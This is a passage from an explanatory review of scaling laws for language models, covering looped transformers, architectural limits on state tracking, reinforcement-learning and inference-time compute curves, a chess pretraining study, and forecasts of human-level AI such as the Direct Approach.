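3. The same block, with the same parameters, runs again on its own output, and repeats this a set number of times.
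4. The last few layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

In the simplest version, the model loops through its whole stack of layers. Four layers looped six times have the same depth as 24 layers and use about as much compute, but have the parameters of only four. The Universal Transformer that Kaplan et al. tested was an early design of this kind.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, first tested looping on artificial tasks. A one-layer transformer could almost never add 32 three-digit numbers correctly, but the same layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right, close to the 100% of an ordinary 12-layer network. On mathematics problems, one layer scored 24.5%, while one layer looped eight times scored 73.2%, the same as eight separate layers. These tasks seem to require many successive steps but not many parameters.

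They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, using an ordinary 24-layer model with a billion parameters as the baseline. Their results include two pairs with almost the same loss, here converted from perplexity:

| Model | Loss | Facts from memory | Questions about a passage | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 2.17 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 33.0 |
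| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 2.17 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 12 layers | 2.10 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 8 layers, looped 3 times | 2.10 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |

The last column covers simple tasks such as following a chain of variable assignments (if a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b, what is d?). At equal loss, the looped models recall facts about as well as the ordinary ones but do much better on these tasks. They also do better on questions about a passage and on mathematics problems, though the gain on mathematics is small in the second pair. Saunshi and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted scores against loss during training.

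The looped models used two to three times as much computation per token. The comparison is still a fair test of the correspondence, which is about loss, but it doesn't show that looping is the best use of compute. At equal compute, the ordinary 24-layer baseline had a loss of 2.00 nats, lower than any looped model's, and memorized more facts. Most looped models still scored well above its 47.5% on reasoning primitives.

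Saunshi et al. got a similar effect without looping by training an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed successive blocks of layers towards similar parameters. With a strong penalty on blocks of four layers, the loss stayed at 2.00 nats, but the score on mathematics problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4% and the score on reasoning primitives rose from 47.5% to 57.2%. With a weak penalty, the score on reasoning primitives fell to 42.5%. The gains depend on the details of the method, and some of the variation may be chance.

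In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), from ByteDance and academia, applied looping on a much larger scale. They trained the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and use four loops, on 7.7 trillion tokens. On most benchmarks, the models matched ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters. After further training on worked reasoning, the larger model scored 76.4% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science problems, compared with 75.3% for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary transformer.

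Ouro and Qwen were trained on different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of looping. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters also take roughly as much computation as one pass through 10 billion. The memory saving is impressive, but the result is about what one would expect if reasoning depended mainly on compute per token.

Zhu and colleagues also found in controlled experiments that small looped and ordinary networks memorized about the same amount of information from invented biographies, roughly 2 bits per parameter. But looping helped networks combine what they had learned. On nested arithmetic problems with up to 24 operations, a two-layer network scored 7.5%, an ordinary 12-layer network scored 34.8%, and a two-layer network looped six times scored 78.0%.

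*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) finds a complementary pattern in mixture-of-experts models, which have many blocks of parameters but use only a few for each token. These models match ordinary transformers with the same total number of parameters on memory tasks but do worse on reasoning. The paper compares models of equal size rather than equal loss, but both results suggest that a model's capacity for facts depends mainly on its number of parameters, while its reasoning depends more on how much computation it can do for each token.

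### Scaling laws for loops

If looping helps reasoning more than loss, a law for loss will undervalue it. In 2026 two groups measured how much it helps loss. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, extended Hoffmann's equation to

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ N_loop)^α + B/D^β

where N_once counts the parameters outside the loop, N_loop those inside it, and r the number of loops. If φ were 1, another pass through the block would reduce the loss as much as adding a new block of the same size. If φ were 0, looping would add cost without any benefit.

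They fitted the equation to 116 runs of networks that were all 20 layers deep, counting repeats, and got φ = 0.46. This means a block that runs four times is worth about 4^0.46, or 1.9, separate blocks but uses as much compute as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters had about the same loss as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. At equal compute, models with four loops had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than ordinary models. The gap was still 0.06 nats in a run with about 20 times the largest compute budget in the fit.

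φ depends on how the model is built and trained, so forecasters can't treat 0.46 as a constant for all looped models. When Schwethelm and colleagues passed two parallel streams of information between loops, φ rose to 0.65. It fell to 0.38 when they saved compute by backpropagating through only the last half of the loops, even though this lowered the loss at a given budget.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that looping makes good use of compute. Looping can make training unstable when each pass amplifies the output of the previous one, so their design, Parcae, keeps the factor that carries the old state forward below 1. They fixed the number of parameters and varied how they divided compute (C) between loops and training text. The best number of loops grew as C^0.40 and the best amount of text as C^0.78, so ten times the compute called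 for about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as much text. These factors multiply to more than ten, which is possible because only the middle third of the layers loop.

The two studies are compatible because they compare looping with different alternatives. The Parcae experiments fix the number of parameters, so extra compute can go only to more loops or more training text. Schwethelm and colleagues also allow a larger ordinary model, which performed better. Looping is therefore more attractive when memory is the constraint than when only compute matters.

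Adding loops after training has limited benefits. Prairie and colleagues found that the loss with T loops follows

L(T) = L_∞ + Ze^(−zT)

and levels off near the number of loops used in training. The Ouro results show a similar limit. The smaller Ouro model's MMLU score rose from 41% with one loop to 67% with four, the number used in training, then slipped to 64% with eight.

The evidence on whether these extra loops specifically help reasoning is mixed. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences between looped and ordinary models on mathematics problems or reasoning primitives beyond the variation between runs, and they call the question unresolved. Their main experiments used at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per model, while Saunshi et al.'s 24-layer baseline used about 1.5 × 10^21 by the 6ND rule. An effect on reasoning might appear only in models that have learned enough to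 score well above chance.

Looping can also lower the loss while barely raising test scores. In *Looping Beyond Twice*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) combined looping with a mixture-of-experts design in which each loop could use different experts. At nearly equal compute, five loops lowered perplexity from 18.36 to 16.54, a drop in loss of about 0.10 nats, but raised average accuracy only from 38.8% to 39.5%. The average doesn't isolate reasoning, so this is weak evidence against Saunshi et al.'s result. But it does show that a new architecture may improve the loss substantially and improve scores on a given set of tests very little.

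### What a network can compute in one pass

Complexity theory gives another reason to expect architectures to differ in reasoning. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row. The task is to find where the ball ends up after a written list of moves, such as "swap the cups in positions 2 and 4". This is a state-tracking problem because each move changes the arrangement that the next one applies to.

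A person would follow the ball one move at a time. A faster method would combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and repeat until one remains. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 moves and 20 for a million. Just counting the moves isn't enough because their order matters, whereas the final position of a dial that clicks left or right depends only on how many clicks there were in each direction.

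A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of rounds before it answers. With limited numerical precision, such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC0, while the cup problem is among the hardest in the class NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as the standard argument assumes, no such transformer can solve the cup problem for lists of every length in a single pass.

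Although Mamba reads the moves in order, a fixed stack of Mamba layers has the same limit as the transformer. Mamba's update multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor and then adds new information, so it can preserve or shrink a number but can't swap it with another. An LSTM doesn't have this limit, because its update is non-linear and it only has to store which of five possible positions the ball is in. The LSTM therefore has an advantage on this problem in principle, despite being worse at predicting text.

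Gated DeltaNet's update is linear too, but it can mix the numbers in its state. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids of attention and recurrent layers can express tasks that neither transformers nor linear recurrent networks can express alone. One example is executing code, which can require a model both to track changing values and to look up earlier lines.

Writing out intermediate steps removes much of the limit. If a transformer writes down the ball's position after each move, the next step requires only the last position and one new move. A thousand moves then take a thousand short steps. In theory, a transformer that can write enough steps can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time.

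Written steps also help a state-space model, but it may have trouble storing the list of moves. Five cups allow ten possible swaps, so each move carries up to 3.3 bits of information and 1,000 moves carry up to about 3,300. A state of fixed size will be too small for a long enough list, whereas attention can access the original text.

Looping gives a network more rounds of computation without making it write anything. Saunshi et al. prove that a looped transformer can simulate T written reasoning steps with T loops. But this works for arbitrarily long problems only if the number of loops can keep growing, and the Parcae and Ouro results suggest that trained models don't benefit much from more loops than they had in training.

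These limits may not visibly affect average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a state that a network can't track, so the network guesses among five equally likely positions. Guessing adds about 1.6 nats to the loss on that token but only 0.00016 nats to the average loss, far less than the random variation between training runs.

The theorems also concern problems of unlimited length, and ordinary text may rarely contain more state changes than a deep transformer can handle. A theorem about what some setting of the parameters can compute doesn't show that training will find that setting. An LSTM that could track the cups might never learn to do so, while a transformer might learn a shortcut that works for every list it is likely to see.

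Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear why the ability to solve particular formal problems should help with unrelated tasks, and they offer a theoretical argument that more expressive networks should also learn more efficiently. Their hybrid reached the transformer's loss with 35% fewer tokens, which is consistent with their argument. But replacing attention layers with recurrent ones changes more than expressivity, so the improvement could have another cause.

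### Whether the findings conflict

The two sides agree on factual knowledge. Saunshi et al. found that looped and ordinary models with the same loss recalled facts roughly equally well, and Mayilvahanan et al.'s tests largely measure knowledge and common sense. The evidence that models with the same loss can perform differently comes mostly from other kinds of task, such as comparing two passages after fine-tuning or following a chain of assignments.

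A plausible explanation is that networks can reach the same loss in different ways. One might store more facts, while another is better at combining them. Mayilvahanan et al.'s Llama and Mamba models had almost the same number of parameters and trained on the same text, so they may have had a similar balance of the two abilities. A looped model has far fewer parameters for its amount of computation, which should make it better at combining facts relative to storing them. That would explain why swapping Llama for Mamba hardly mattered while looping did.

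Researchers still disagree about how far the correspondence extends. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that other architectures are unlikely to change the curve much, because their result held for Llama, GPT and Mamba. Saunshi et al.'s results count against this. So does an earlier technique, which Mayilvahanan et al. cite, where gradually adding layers during training gives better accuracy at a given perplexity. The correspondence probably fails for some architectures on tasks with several dependent steps. The size of the failure is much less certain, since the clearest evidence comes from one group's billion-parameter models and a few simple tasks.

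A better test would be to train transformers, state-space models and looped models on the same text, with enough reasoning in it for all of them to score well above chance. Researchers could then compare checkpoints with equal loss on problems where they control the number of steps. If the scores stayed equal as the problems got longer, the correspondence between loss and score would hold for reasoning as well as knowledge. Until then, a forecaster can use a transformer's loss-to-score curve for another architecture with some confidence on tests of knowledge, but should refit it for tests of multi-step reasoning.

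## Reasoning gained from reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

Even a loss-to-score curve refitted for multi-step reasoning would describe a model only after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning and let it write out long reasoning before it answers. The 2020 and 2022 equations include neither of these methods, though both can greatly raise the model's reasoning scores.

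Those equations predict loss on text from the scale of pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, whether or not they resemble human text. Inference-time compute leaves the network's parameters unchanged, so the equations predict the same loss for a model whether it answers immediately or after 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

### From sampled attempts to updated parameters

Reinforcement learning for reasoning works best on problems whose answers a program can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical procedure on mathematics problems:

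1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same problem, choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program gives each solution a reward based on whether its final answer is correct.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for that problem from each solution's reward. The difference is the solution's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those in solutions with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how much any one update can change.
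5. The updated model writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training makes every token in a correct solution more likely, including those in any pointless detours, because the reward applies to the whole solution.

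If all 16 sampled solutions to a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16. The chance is 15% for a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts and 81% for one that succeeds once in 10. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that already succeeds occasionally.

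### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the success rate rises with reinforcement-learning compute. They fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the average success rate on held-out problems, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Khatri and colleagues treat B and C_mid as measures of efficiency.

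In this invented example, the model starts at 20% and C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | A = 60%, B = 1 | A = 60%, B = 2 | A = 70%, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | 20.4% | 24.5% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 59.6% | 65.5% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 60.0% | 69.5% |

A more efficient recipe reaches the same ceiling sooner, while a higher ceiling leaves a lasting advantage.

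On a logarithmic compute axis this curve is S-shaped, unlike the power laws for loss, which fall fastest at the start. Well above C_mid, though, the remaining shortfall, A − R, is close to (A − R₀)(C_mid/C)^B, a power law in which A corresponds to the irreducible loss in Hoffmann's equation. Khatri and colleagues chose the S-shape because it gave more stable fits than a power law and because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

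When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training run, the equation closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. It was similarly accurate for a much larger mixture-of-experts model when fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a 45,000 GPU-hour run. These are impressive forecasts for a noisy kind of training, but they extrapolate by a factor of two or three, while developers use pretraining laws to extrapolate much further. The forecasts are also for performance on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems.

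The ceiling depends on the training recipe, so it clearly isn't a constant of mathematics problems in the way that the irreducible loss is supposed to be a constant of text. With an early version of the recipe, doing the arithmetic in the network's output layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it. The pretrained model was the same in each comparison, so its pretraining loss can't explain the change. Some of the apparent differences in ceiling may be differences in learning speed, since many of the runs were fairly short. The precision change also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe had improved.

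### Other equations fit too

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a power law with no ceiling. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that the error rate, 1 − R, fell roughly as C^(−k). The exponent k grew with the number of parameters N:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

Larger models learned more efficiently, but the improvement slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. A fit to the smaller models predicted the efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model well. The same form also described Llama 3 models, so it isn't specific to one model family. Tan and colleagues present this as evidence that the law doesn't depend on the architecture, but Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are both transformers.

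The third candidate is a log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the S-shaped curve on two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both equations were fitted to the first 200 steps and then extended to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run trained on mathematics and code began to level off, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

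That result is less contradictory than it sounds, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. The log-linear law must eventually fail, since it would take the success rate past 100%. The power law without a ceiling predicts perfect scores at infinite compute, which may be too optimistic if some problems remain unsolvable. None of these studies covers a wide enough range of compute to show which curve is right, and the choice matters most for forecasts far beyond the measured range.

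The gains may also be narrow. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but hardly helped with code or science questions, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma models the same mathematics training and found that their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. The team's forecasts were also less reliable for code and planning than for mathematics. A smooth curve on one kind of problem is therefore weak evidence for a scaling law for reasoning in general.

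### Longer reasoning and more samples

The simplest way to use more inference-time compute is to let the model write more before it answers. A 10,000-token solution takes at least 100 times as much compute to generate as a 100-token one. The model can use its earlier steps as notes, which lets it get around much of the limit on what it can compute in a single pass. The effects of inference-time compute and reinforcement learning are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning trains the model to use the extra tokens well. When Khatri and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 during training, the model improved more slowly at first, but the fitted ceiling on its performance was higher.

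Another approach is to sample many complete solutions and choose among them. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 40% for 10 attempts and 99.4% for 100. But the user still has to find the correct answer. A program can do this for code with good tests. For other problems, developers may train a second model, a verifier, to score the solutions, or take the most common answer. Taking the most common answer fails if the model makes a particular mistake more often than it gives the correct answer, however many samples it produces.

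Search combines these approaches by scoring partial solutions and continuing the promising ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating longer reasoning, repeated sampling and search as one interchangeable "budget", since they need different resources and fail in different ways. A scaling curve for one may be of little use in predicting how another scales.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found that a power law often described how the share of problems solved at least once grows with the number of attempts, k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) states that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of k. This is puzzling at first because, for any single problem with success probability p per attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially.

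Averaging over easy and hard problems can explain the difference. Suppose that success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing all k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1. A test with more very hard problems would give a smaller exponent. Nothing in this calculation depends on a transformer, or even on a neural network. A power law of this kind could therefore hold for any system that makes independent attempts, but it would reflect the mix of problems as much as the system's ability to reason.

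### How far inference-time compute can replace pretraining

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested how best to use a fixed amount of inference compute. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. One method had the model revise its answer repeatedly, and another searched for solutions with a verifier that scored each step. They had to fine-tune models for both methods.

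The best method depended on how hard the problem was for the model. Revision tended to help on easier problems, where the first attempt was often nearly right. Harder problems benefited more from separate attempts or search, which can explore different approaches. Choosing the method by difficulty used about a quarter of the compute to match the usual practice of sampling many solutions and taking the one the verifier rated highest. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, for which Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per problem.

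They then compared the model with one about 14 times larger, at equal total compute. The larger model takes more compute to pretrain and to run, so the comparison depends on how many tokens the developer expects to generate. With extra inference-time compute, the smaller model could outperform the larger one on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and more pretraining was the better use of compute. Inference-time compute therefore can't simply be added to C in the old equations at a fixed conversion rate.

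*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model with the right search method beat a 405-billion-parameter model on the same kind of mathematics problems, but the best method again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared methods on eight open models and four reasoning datasets. No method was always best, but for each type of model the best result kept improving as the compute budget grew.

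However, longer reasoning isn't always better. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers to each science question and split them by length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were less consistent. Plotting accuracy against length across different questions confounds length with difficulty, because models tend to write more when a question is hard.

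Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, controlled the difficulty directly. They gave five models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, simple tasks of increasing length, such as adding n numbers. Success fell roughly as

p(n) = p_∞ + (p₀ − p_∞)e^(−n/ν)

where p₀ is the success rate for very short tasks and p_∞ is the level it approaches for very long ones. The constant ν sets the length over which performance decays. For addition it was 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, and it grew as N^0.69, so doubling the parameters made it about 1.6 times as long. Apart from the floor, this is the decay one would expect from independent errors, with a risk per number of about 3.7% in the smallest model and 0.3% in the largest.

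Larger models were more reliable, but their correct answers were no shorter. As the tasks grew, the number of tokens in correct answers increased at about the same rate for every model size, and each token takes more compute in a larger model. These are simple tasks with known procedures, so the exponent of 0.69 may not apply to problems where the model has to find an approach.

Some theory also predicts regular gains from inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a random walk through a network of skills and derives that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. As with the reinforcement-learning curves, this linear rise can hold only until accuracy nears its limit.

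### The chess study

Linking these curves to the earlier scaling laws requires varying pretraining and reinforcement learning together, which is very expensive with language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. They pretrained transformers of 10 sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games. The 11 pretraining budgets ranged from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

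Next they taught the models to reason in chess moves. Each training example listed several ways the game might continue and ended with a choice of one. Finally they used reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single best line of play. A model got a reward of 1 if it found every move in the line and 0 if it missed any.

Hoffmann's equation fitted the pretraining losses well, with exponents of 0.40 for parameters and 0.68 for data. The parameter exponent is close to the 0.35 in the 2024 refit of Hoffmann's language data, but the data exponent is nearly twice the refit's 0.37. Both sets of networks were transformers, so the difference is further evidence that the data influence the exponent. It also fits poorly with the idea that the softmax fixes the exponent at 1/3, unless chess doesn't meet that argument's conditions.

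Before reinforcement learning, the model size that gave the lowest loss at each budget also gave close to the best puzzle accuracy. Shen and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on four of the ten sizes, with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, starting from 36 pretrained checkpoints in all. It substantially raised the share of puzzles solved on one attempt. Within each run they fitted a straight line to this score against the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, and combined the lines into

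R = f(L) + g(N, D)(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, D the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute used for reinforcement learning and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL.

Pretraining loss predicted performance after extensive reinforcement learning better than performance just before it. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, its rank correlation with the fitted score was 0.93 in absolute value at 10^16 FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10^20. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope of improvement and the logarithm of the token count.

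The figure of 0.99 needs some caution because it relies on extrapolation. With the study's batch sizes and response limits, the 20-million-parameter model must have used less than 10^19 FLOP, so its score at 10^20 extends the fitted line more than tenfold. Shen and colleagues found that the law predicted runs left out of the fit when they supplied the measured pretraining loss. But a rank correlation shows only that the order is right, and every model had the same kind of architecture, pretraining data and later training. The study therefore doesn't show that a transformer and a state-space model with equal loss would gain equally from reinforcement learning.

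The law also implies that loss alone isn't enough to forecast a score, since C_RL appears separately. As the total budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning grew too, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Starting reinforcement learning too early worked badly because the model had too few successes to learn from.

Shen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter language model taken between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. But all the checkpoints came from one run, in which loss fell as the token count rose, so the experiment can't separate the effects of loss and token count.

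### What reinforcement learning adds

On one interpretation, reinforcement learning draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. A pretrained model may be capable of several approaches to a problem but rarely use the one that works, and rewards make it use that approach more often. The old laws would still apply to reasoning indirectly, because pretraining loss would determine how much ability reinforcement learning could draw out. The chess correlations fit this view, as does Pachocki's idea of latent capabilities.

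Results with many attempts per problem also support it. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt, but that the original models matched or beat the trained ones when both had many attempts. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their comparisons on mathematics, with up to 1,024 attempts. In the chess study, reinforcement learning hardly improved the larger models' success rate over 16 attempts, and additional pretraining often helped more.

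The other interpretation is that reinforcement learning builds new capability and is a separate axis of scaling. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics training raised a Qwen model's success on BoxNet, a planning task it had rarely solved, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024 attempts. On hard chess puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the model's top three choices. It also made wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why success over many attempts on these puzzles improved so little.

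Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the first view predicts. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new to the model, because 16 samples have a 44% chance of missing a strategy that it uses 5% of the time.

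Counting successes over many attempts can't settle the dispute either. If training raises the probability of a correct solution from 0.01% to 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. The model could already produce the solution before training, but the increase looks like a new ability. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing the weights on a fixed set of strategies can increase or decrease success over many attempts.

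The claim that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a pretrained model already has is almost impossible to refute if taken literally. A softmax gives every token some probability, so the model could in principle produce any proof by chance. But if that would take a billion billion attempts, saying the model already had the ability is hardly useful. It is more useful to ask how rare a solution can be before training can no longer find and strengthen it.

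When the training recipe is fixed, pretraining loss seems to be very informative about the result of reinforcement learning, at least in chess. But Khatri and colleagues got different performance ceilings from the same pretrained model by changing the recipe, and scores also rise with the amount of reinforcement learning. Pretraining scaling laws can therefore help predict the starting point and perhaps the rate of improvement, but a forecast of reasoning needs a second curve with its own constants.

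### Evidence from outside transformers

The fits by Khatri, Tan, Cheng, Shen, Laber and their colleagues all describe transformers. Researchers have measured related curves for other networks, mainly in games. The most direct evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a convolutional network on Starpilot, a shooting game, and an LSTM-based network on Craftax, a game of exploration and survival.

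They measured performance by Elo, the chess rating system, counting a win when one agent outscored another on the same level. For each game they fitted a log-linear law to runs with 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP. Ten times the compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough to beat the agent with less compute about four times in five. At 10^19 FLOP, 100 times the top of the fitted range, both agents fell about 80 points short of the forecast, which lowers the expected win rate by about 11 percentage points.

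The choice of measure was crucial, since the average game score didn't extrapolate nearly as well. The smooth overall trend for the Craftax agents also hid a reversal. Over one range of budgets, a smaller network overtook a larger one as compute increased. Zheng and colleagues suspect this happened because the agents stopped fighting enemies once they learned to enter the dungeon, so they needed less capacity and benefited more from extra experience. They doubt that a single scaling law holds for every reinforcement-learning problem.

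Gains from inference-time compute are also older than transformers. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program with a convolutional network, which played far better when it could search ahead and improved further with more time to search. It learned only by playing against itself, so reinforcement learning can create great skill without pretraining on human games. But Go has a small set of legal moves and a clear winner, while a language model starting from random parameters would almost never write a correct proof to reward.

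These results are evidence that architectures other than transformers can improve predictably with reinforcement learning or inference-time compute. They don't show that the curves for language models apply to those architectures. Zheng and colleagues used a different network for each of the two games and didn't train a transformer on either, so a difference between their slopes could come from the network, the game or both.

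## Forecasts that treat scaling laws as laws of general reasoning

Well-known forecasts of human-level AI usually rest on the argument that because loss falls predictably with scale, general reasoning will come with lower loss. They usually don't fit separate curves for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Most make the argument in words, but the Direct Approach of 2023 turns it into a calculation, which makes its assumptions much easier to check.

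### From falling loss to general reasoning

The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the inference its best-known form soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, proposed that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale. Four years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the trend to make a dated forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). Written out as premises, the reasoning behind such forecasts goes roughly like this:

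1. A language model's loss keeps falling as developers add parameters, text and compute.
2. Developers will go on adding them for several more orders of magnitude.
3. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, it can lower its loss further only by learning to follow the reasoning in the text.
4. A low enough loss therefore brings the ability to reason about as well as the people who wrote the text, on any subject they wrote about.
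5. Developers can reach that loss with the text and hardware they will have.

The 2020 and 2022 fits support the claim that loss keeps falling, as far as one trusts the extrapolation. They contain no evidence about investment or how much text is left. Most of the disagreement is about whether lower loss eventually requires reasoning.

Branwen suggests how scaling could produce general reasoning. A large network may behave like an ensemble of many smaller ones, whose average favours simple explanations. If the data are few or easy, the network can do well using superficial patterns and memorized answers. Hard, varied data force it to learn the rule that produced the text, and the rule also works on new problems.

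Learning to predict text probably does teach a network some reasoning, since models trained this way have learned to do arithmetic and write working programs. But a network can also lower its loss without reasoning better. In Saunshi et al., looped and ordinary models reached the same loss but scored very differently on simple reasoning tasks. Training on average loss also does little to teach a network reasoning skills that rarely improve its predictions.

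The premises also don't specify how low the loss has to be. Pachocki thinks that near the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, which is close to Branwen's view. But OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is. Pachocki expects new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code, though he doesn't know what they will be.

Aschenbrenner avoids this by extrapolating from earlier models. According to the abstract of a talk on the essay, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), training compute grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by another 0.5, so "effective compute" grows tenfold each year. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and expects another jump of that size by 2027.

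Four years at those rates would multiply effective compute by 10,000. With an optimal split between parameters and text, Hoffmann's equation then predicts that the reducible loss will fall to about 24% of its starting value, or 19% with the 2024 refit. The equation doesn't relate that fall to school ages. Aschenbrenner assumes that each tenfold increase will add about as much ability as the one before. He also counts "unhobbling" (changes such as giving models tools) separately, which amounts to accepting that some gains happen outside the loss curve.

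### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to derive how a model's abilities depend on its loss instead of assuming the relationship. Their method, the Direct Approach, starts from how long a model can imitate a person at some task before a trained expert notices. If nobody could tell a model's research papers from a scientist's, the model could presumably do that part of the scientist's job.

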